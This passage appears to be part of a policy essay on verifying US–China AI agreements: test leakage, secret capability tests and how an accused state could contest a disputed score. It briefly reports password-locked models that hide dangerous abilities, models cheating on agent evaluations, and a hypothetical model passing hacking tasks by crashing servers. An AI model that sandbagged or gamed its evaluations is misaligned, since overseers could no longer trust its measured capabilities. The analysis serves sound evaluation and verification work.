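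In these experiments the leak made models look more capable, whereas a government accused of having a dangerous model would want it to look less capable. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to hide a dangerous ability unless the user supplies a password. A leak could have a larger effect in this direction, because a model that recognises a task can fail it however capable it is. But the models in all these experiments were far weaker than today's best, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what would happen in a dispute.

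Rewording the questions may not be enough to make a leaked test usable again. Some of the models in Xiao and Cheng's data had trained on the reworded questions, and comparing scores on the reworded and original questions did not reveal the leak. It became visible only when these models scored about 33 points lower on newly written questions. A tester who shows tasks to the accused should therefore expect to replace them rather than just edit them.

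A leak matters less if every developer has seen the same questions. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on reworded versions, no model moved more than three places. An agreement that compared countries' models would therefore be less sensitive to an old public leak than one that set a fixed score. But in a dispute, the tester would disclose tasks to only one side, and a one-sided leak can change rankings. One of the models deliberately trained on the original questions fell 17 places on a mathematics test when the questions were reworded.

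Testers cannot count on detecting a leak afterwards. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works consistently across different kinds of leak, access and training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even a test with restricted access may reach a developer's training data indirectly, for example if one model learns from another's outputs.

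According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), hard questions are less likely to leak by accident because specialists write them and fewer people receive them. After a leak, much of a test's remaining value may therefore lie in a few hard questions. A tester looking for dangerous abilities would be especially reluctant to disclose these questions, but the accused may most need to check how they were scored.

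### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have not announced any agreement whose violation could be shown by testing a model. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet next by November. China confirmed both in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

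*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that, before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. One government could use such a channel to accuse the other, and the other could reply, but the announcements did not mention anyone who would decide between them.

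The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should communicate about safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention testing or disputes. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

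The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This promise is more specific, but testing a model would reveal little about whether a government was keeping it. The promise concerns who gives the orders in an army, and the same model could be used either way.

Accusations based partly on secret material have already begun. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with a classified annex. One of its public findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A Chinese company could respond to the public findings, but it could not know whether the annex contained further evidence against it. The committee is not a court and its report binds nobody in China, but Congress could use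 it to justify new restrictions.

### What verification proposals offer the accused

Researchers have put much more work into catching violations of a future AI agreement than into hearing the accused. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a way for one party to gain confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars to evade detection. A tester who accepts that assumption has good reason to keep test tasks secret, because a government with that budget could afford to train a model specifically for them. The paper does not cover collective decision-making procedures, so it leaves open who would decide whether a disputed detection was correct.

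*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews to examine how different verification methods could cover one another's weaknesses. Combining methods could indirectly help an innocent government, since an accuser with several kinds of evidence would depend less on one secret test. But the paper's stated aim is to verify compliance, and its listed goals do not include a procedure for answering an accusation. It also notes that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in detail.

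That emphasis is understandable, because designing a hearing is pointless if nobody can detect a violation. But detection and the design of the hearing affect each other. If the agreement lets the accused examine the evidence, its designers need a kind of test that survives being examined, and they have to choose it before anyone makes an accusation.

### Whether shared interests can replace a court

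There is a strong case that the domestic procedures cannot work between states. Without a judge to order disclosure, a special advocate would have to argue with the accuser over what to disclose, and the accuser would decide what went into the gist.

The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty partly supports this view. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. American officials said they had given Moscow more detail in private. Russia denied the accusation and complained that it was vague. After the United States publicly named the missile, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said its range was within the limit. In 2019 Russia put the missile on display, and American officials stayed away because a display could not show how far it flew. The treaty ended that August. Russia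 had answered more specifically once the accusation was more specific, much as the Strasbourg court would have expected, but no judge could decide whether its answer was true.

The opposing case is that states have resolved such disputes without judges. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break a treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The two sides argued about it for years, partly in a standing commission the treaty's parties used for such complaints, and in 1987 the Soviets let a group from the US Congress visit the site. In 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. No court had ordered them to, but by then they wanted further arms agreements and the radar was an obstacle.

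Supporters of AI co-operation make a similar argument. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that shared, extreme risks can lead even rivals to co-operate. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) says the United States has a security interest in co-operating even if it does not trust China or slow its own AI development. Thorbecke thinks that appealing to each side's self-interest may achieve more than an accord between leaders. She notes that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including independent tests of severe risks, and that DeepSeek hired outsiders to check whether one of its models could escape human control. A government whose companies do this already has some evidence to show a state that accuses it.

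The leaders also have reasons to keep talking. AsiaOne reports that they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still to settle. A government that makes a reckless accusation about AI in November may need the other's help with something else in December. This gives the accuser a reason to check its evidence and the accused a reason to offer more than a denial. But a government could also keep quiet about a real violation to protect a trade deal.

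Shared interests help less in settling who is right. Two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about whether a model passed a test. Repeated dealings give an accuser a reason to be careful only if other governments eventually learn whether its accusations were sound. The accusation about the Krasnoyarsk radar could be checked because satellites could photograph the site and visitors could walk around it. If an accuser never reveals its AI tests, it may never face consequences for a mistake, just as an agency in a closed hearing may not. If it published its old test tasks after replacing them, others could at least check its past results, although the accused might wait years to be cleared.

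## A disputed AI test result, worked through step by step

The dispute in this section is invented. States A and B have agreed not to run any AI model that passes at least 120 of the 200 tasks (60%) in a particular hacking test. The tasks require a model to break into simulated servers. A wrote them and keeps them secret. It secretly obtains a copy of B's newest model, tests it, and reports that the model passed 131 tasks (65.5%). B denies breaching the agreement.

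The 200 tasks are a sample of those A could have written, and a different sample might have given a different score. Statisticians allow for this with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure about 95 times in 100. Here the interval is about 59% to 72%, so the model's real ability could be just under the limit.

Suppose also that the agreement created a panel to hear such disputes, with one member from each state and a chair from a third country. Rival states have nothing like this now. The panel can make findings but cannot force either government to do anything.

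### What A has to keep secret

A begins by saying that everything about the test is secret except the accusation. The panel asks A to list what it wants to withhold and give a reason for each item, much as Judge Ericksen did in Nazira Haji Zada's case. The list covers the number of passes, the model's version, the settings, the marking rules, the tasks and their answers, the records of what the model did, and how A got its copy of the model.

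Testers already publish several of these things without giving away their tasks. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a language test that withholds only the live test items and their scoring material. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on non-public tests. CAISI (2026) published the model's score on each test, including 44% on a secret programming test, along with the main settings and a 95% interval for its overall rating. It had also committed to a set of tests in advance, which mattered because the model looked about six months more advanced on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI was not accusing anyone of breaking an agreement, but a government that can publish this much in a routine report has little reason to withhold it when making an accusation.

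B might also ask who else has seen the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test, and has exclusive access to part of it. If A had shared its hacking tasks with one of its own companies, A would find it harder to argue that no outsider could safely read them.

With technical advice, the panel can decide whether publishing the marking rules would help B cheat. But it cannot tell whether revealing how A got the model would endanger someone, because A will not show its intelligence files to a panel that includes a member from B. SIAC, by contrast, can read such files before it upholds secrecy. The agreement should therefore let A keep its source secret without proving the danger, but not let A use anything the source said as evidence. A should also lose the right to rely on any other item it withholds without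 giving a reason.

In this example, A agrees to release the counts, version, settings and marking method. It withholds the tasks, the answers, the model's attempts and its source.

### Two versions of the gist

A could tell B only the gist, that B's model scored above the limit. B can deny this, but it cannot tell whether the model passed 61% of the tasks or 95%, so it cannot make its best argument, which is that the score is too close to the limit to prove a breach.

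A fuller gist might read: "We tested the version you finished on 12 May, with its safety filters removed. It had one attempt at each of 200 tasks, and our marking program passed 131." This does not expose any task, but it lets B calculate the interval itself and see that it includes 60%. B can also see that twelve wrongly marked passes would bring the model under the limit, so it can ask an advocate to look for such errors. If the agreement covers only models as the public uses them, B can object to the removal of the filters.

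A few facts, such as the date of the test, need more care. If A had tested the model over the internet instead of on its own copy, B might have been able to use the date to find all 200 tasks in its servers' records.

A published test shows how B's argument about the interval would work. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested models on Australian medical rules and kept 112 of his 142 questions private. Before running any models, he decided that if a result's interval crossed the threshold, the result would count as undecided and he would need more questions. The best model scored 92.7%, with an interval of about 87% to 96%. The threshold was 95%, so he could not say whether the model had met it, and he estimated that he would need about 350 questions to show that it fell short. He disclosed that he had raised the threshold from 90% after seeing earlier results, but an agreement between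 states could not allow such a change.

Under Epstein's rule, A has not proved a breach. If the model kept passing 65.5% of tasks, A would need to test it on about 305 tasks before the whole interval lay above 60%.

A can reasonably reply that the agreement bans a score of 60% on this test, and the model scored more than that. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider range of similar questions. The interval of 59% to 72% applies to the wider range. If only the 200 tasks matter, the main uncertainty is whether the model would do equally well on a second attempt. When Epstein ran one model twice, 2.8% of its results changed. At that rate, five or six of A's 200 results would change, some in each direction, so the model would be unlikely to lose twelve passes.

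So A probably wins at this stage if the agreement is about the test score, but the result is undecided if it is about the ability behind the score. The second reading fits the purpose of the ban better, because the states are worried about the ability rather than these particular 200 tasks, but the first is easier to apply. The negotiators would need to choose between them before anyone tests a model.

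The parties could not assume that testers would report uncertainty unless the agreement required it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI tests and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026) reports that in one public ranking, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to report uncertainty. The network's ten members include the United States and the European Union, but China is not listed as a member.

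To make the gist work between states, the agreement only needs to specify what a gist must contain, because no judge can send back a vague one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, offers a possible form. It asks for the number of questions, the uncertainty, the exact version of the model, what score would show a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose that score beforehand. If A refuses to give the counts, the panel should disregard the result.

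If A gives B an exact score for every new model, B can make small changes until a model scores 59%, whether or not it has become any safer. This is the main risk, and A could reduce it by giving exact counts only when it makes an accusation.

### Twenty sample tasks

B next asks to see some of the tasks. Under the American standard for a substitution, the samples must help B make its defence, which here means checking the result.

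A could release sample tasks that it wrote but never used, as *M-GATE* does, without compromising the test. These would show B what the tasks look like and might reveal confusing instructions, but they would not show whether A marked the real tasks correctly. McCaslin and colleagues also allow testers to black out dangerous details in an example. In a hacking task, A might black out the detail that B needs to check the marking.

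The panel therefore asks A for 20 real tasks, with records of what the model did on each. If A chose the tasks, it could pick the 20 it was surest about, so the panel draws them at random from the 131 passes. Suppose A has marked 14 of those passes wrongly, though nobody knows this yet. A random draw of 20 would include about two of them on average, and would miss all 14 about 9% of the time. A draw from all 200 tasks would miss all 14 about 22% of the time.

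B's engineers find two tasks that A's marking program wrongly counted as successes. In both, the model had crashed the server without breaking into it.

A must now retire the 20 tasks, a tenth of its test, because B has seen them. They still count in this dispute, since the model attempted them before B saw them. A could measure the next model almost as precisely with the remaining 180 tasks, with an interval about 14 percentage points wide instead of 13. The bigger problems are that experts have to write replacements and that B has learned more about what A tests for. After ten such disputes, none of the original tasks would be left, and B might provoke disputes to collect the tasks.

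A could write extra tasks in advance. *NitiBench+* (2026) describes a Thai legal test with 498 published cases, 500 kept secret for ranking models, and another 672 held in reserve. But replacements have to be about as hard as the tasks they replace. On Epstein's test, models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. A difference that large would matter in a dispute over a score 5.5 points above the limit.

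Between states, the panel would have to draw the samples, and the agreement would have to limit how often B can ask for them and set a penalty if A refuses. The panel could count each task that A refuses to show as a failure. In this case, that would leave 111 passes, or 55.5%, and A would lose.

### An advocate who can read the rest

Two mistakes in 20 suggest about 13 among all 131 passes, which would be enough to bring the model under the limit. But B has seen only 20 of the passes, and A will not release the other 111.

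B wants to send one of its own scientists to read them, as cleared counsel would in an American court. A refuses, because it could not stop her from telling her government what she had read. B could instead use someone more like a special advocate, if the two governments changed how the role works.

Before any dispute arose, the two governments would agree on a list of perhaps ten specialists from other countries. When B needed an advocate, it would choose one from the list, and A could not object to the choice. The UK's taint check can exclude the most useful advocate, but the two governments would find it harder to exclude that person from a list they wrote before knowing what the dispute would be about.

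The advocate would need a place on the list instead of a national security clearance. The advocate would work on a computer with no internet connection, in a third country that had made leaking the tasks a crime. The panel's staff would keep the advocate's notes, so that A's officials could not collect them as British officials collected Rachel Toney's.

The advocate should also be able to keep questioning B after reading the tasks. The British ban on contact would waste B's main advantage, its engineers' knowledge of how the model behaves. The advocate could send written questions through the panel's staff, who would check that the questions did not give away a task. A could object, but the panel would decide. For example, the advocate might ask what the model does when it gets stuck. If B's engineers answered that it sometimes shuts down whatever is blocking it, the advocate could search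 the records for other crashes. Some questions would still reveal something about the tasks, but A can replace a task.

The advocate would need the full record of each attempt, and a careful tester should already have it. The International Network advises testers to keep the model's inputs, its outputs and the marker's logs. NIST encourages testers to share such records so that others can find mistakes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results task by task where possible, because outsiders can learn little from a total score.

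After reading all 131 records, the advocate finds 14 wrongly marked as passes, including the two that B found. This number is plausible. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of the logs from one of CAISI's internal tests showed a model succeeding by cheating. Private tests can have much higher error rates. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, although expert mathematicians had written and checked them. Epoch AI had published only twelve of the problems, too few for outsiders to discover the scale of the errors.

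### What to do with the 14 mistakes

A proposes dropping the 14 tasks. That leaves 117 passes out of 186, or 62.9%, with an interval of about 56% to 70%. The score is still above the 60% limit, but the case for a breach is much weaker. At this pass rate, A would need nearly 1,100 tasks for the whole interval to lie above the limit.

B says the 14 passes should count as failures, because the model never broke into those servers. That leaves 117 out of 200, or 58.5%, which is under the limit even if only the test score matters.

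*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how Epoch AI dealt with both kinds of mistake in January 2026. Epoch re-marked the existing answers if its marking program was at fault, and if the problem was wrong, it corrected the problem and reran the stronger models on it. Here the marking program was at fault, which favours B. But A can reply that a model that had found an easy way to pass did not need to try the hard way, so its crashes do not show that it could not break in.

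The fairest solution is to stop the program from rewarding crashes and run the 14 tasks again while the advocate watches. The model would need to pass only three to reach the limit of 120. Both sides would have to agree that A's copy of the model is genuine, and A would have to run it without B seeing the tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for keeping tasks hidden, in which NIST tests volunteers' models in a sequestered environment on data kept from their developers. B would not accept an American site if A were the United States, but the same arrangement could work in a third country.

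An independent body might do some of the advocate's work. Where a tester cannot publish sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then makes a public statement about them. This would be simpler, and fewer people would see the tasks. But someone checking a report's accuracy may not ask B's engineers what the model does when it gets stuck, because that is not part of the job. The advocate has a reason to look for the explanation that helps B.

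If A refuses to let the advocate read the records, it should not be allowed to rely on the result at all. Otherwise B would have to trust 111 passes that nobody outside A's government had checked, even though a tenth of the passes B had seen were wrong.

### When the result is still too close

Suppose the model passes five of the 14 tasks when A runs them again. Its total is now 122 out of 200, or 61%, with an interval of about 54% to 67%. If the agreement limits the test score itself, B is two passes over the limit and loses. If it limits the model's ability, the result is still undecided, and the agreement needs a rule for what happens next.

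A could rely on the UK Supreme Court's reasoning in *U3* that a government may act on a real possibility of danger without proving the danger exists, which is reasonable when the danger is serious. But the court was deferring to a minister who answers to Parliament. A is not accountable to anyone in B, and A's companies might profit if B had to withdraw a model.

The panel could instead leave both sides where they were, as the US Supreme Court did in the dispute over the A-12 aircraft. But that would favour B if B was already running the model, and would favour A if B had promised to wait for the panel's decision.

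A better rule would put some pressure on both states. B could restrict the model to a small group of users for, say, 60 days while A wrote more tasks and tested it again. If A did not produce the tasks in time, the restriction would end. If the result was still undecided after the second test, A would lose, because it chose to make the accusation and controls the evidence. B might therefore sometimes keep running a dangerous model. The negotiators could reduce that risk by setting the limit lower, so that a model had to be clearly below the dangerous level to be safe from an accusation.

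The agreement should also require the panel to treat A's copy as genuine if B refuses to help authenticate it. The agreement has to state this rule because the *Corfu Channel* case shows that an international court might not apply it otherwise.

A faces weaker penalties than it would in a domestic court. If it refuses to show the samples or admit the advocate, the panel can reject its accusation, and A then loses the right to impose any sanctions the agreement allows. But A can still impose sanctions of its own, so the penalty matters only if A wants the agreement to survive or needs other countries' support.

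### A verdict on each device

| Device | Verdict | Reason | Strongest objection to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying secrecy item by item | Transfers if changed | A panel can judge whether releasing something would spoil the test, but must take A's word about its sources. | A can describe almost anything as a clue to its source. |
| Gist | Transfers if changed | The counts let B argue that the result is too close to call and expose no task, but the agreement has to require them. | Exact scores, given repeatedly, help B adjust a model to finish just under the limit. |
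| Substitution of sample tasks | Transfers if changed | A random draw by the panel lets B check the marking, and A can replace the tasks. | B can provoke disputes to collect more tasks. |
| Special advocate | Transfers if changed | B can choose from a list that both governments have already accepted, and keep answering the advocate's questions. | The governments may never agree on a list, or may agree only on people who know too little. |
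| Cleared counsel | Does not transfer | A cannot stop B's own lawyer or scientist from telling B's government about the tasks. | B's own scientists know the model best, and no outsider can fully replace them. |
| Making the accuser lose if it refuses to disclose | Transfers if changed | The agreement can make A give up its accusation and any agreed sanctions. | A can impose its own sanctions whatever the panel decides. |
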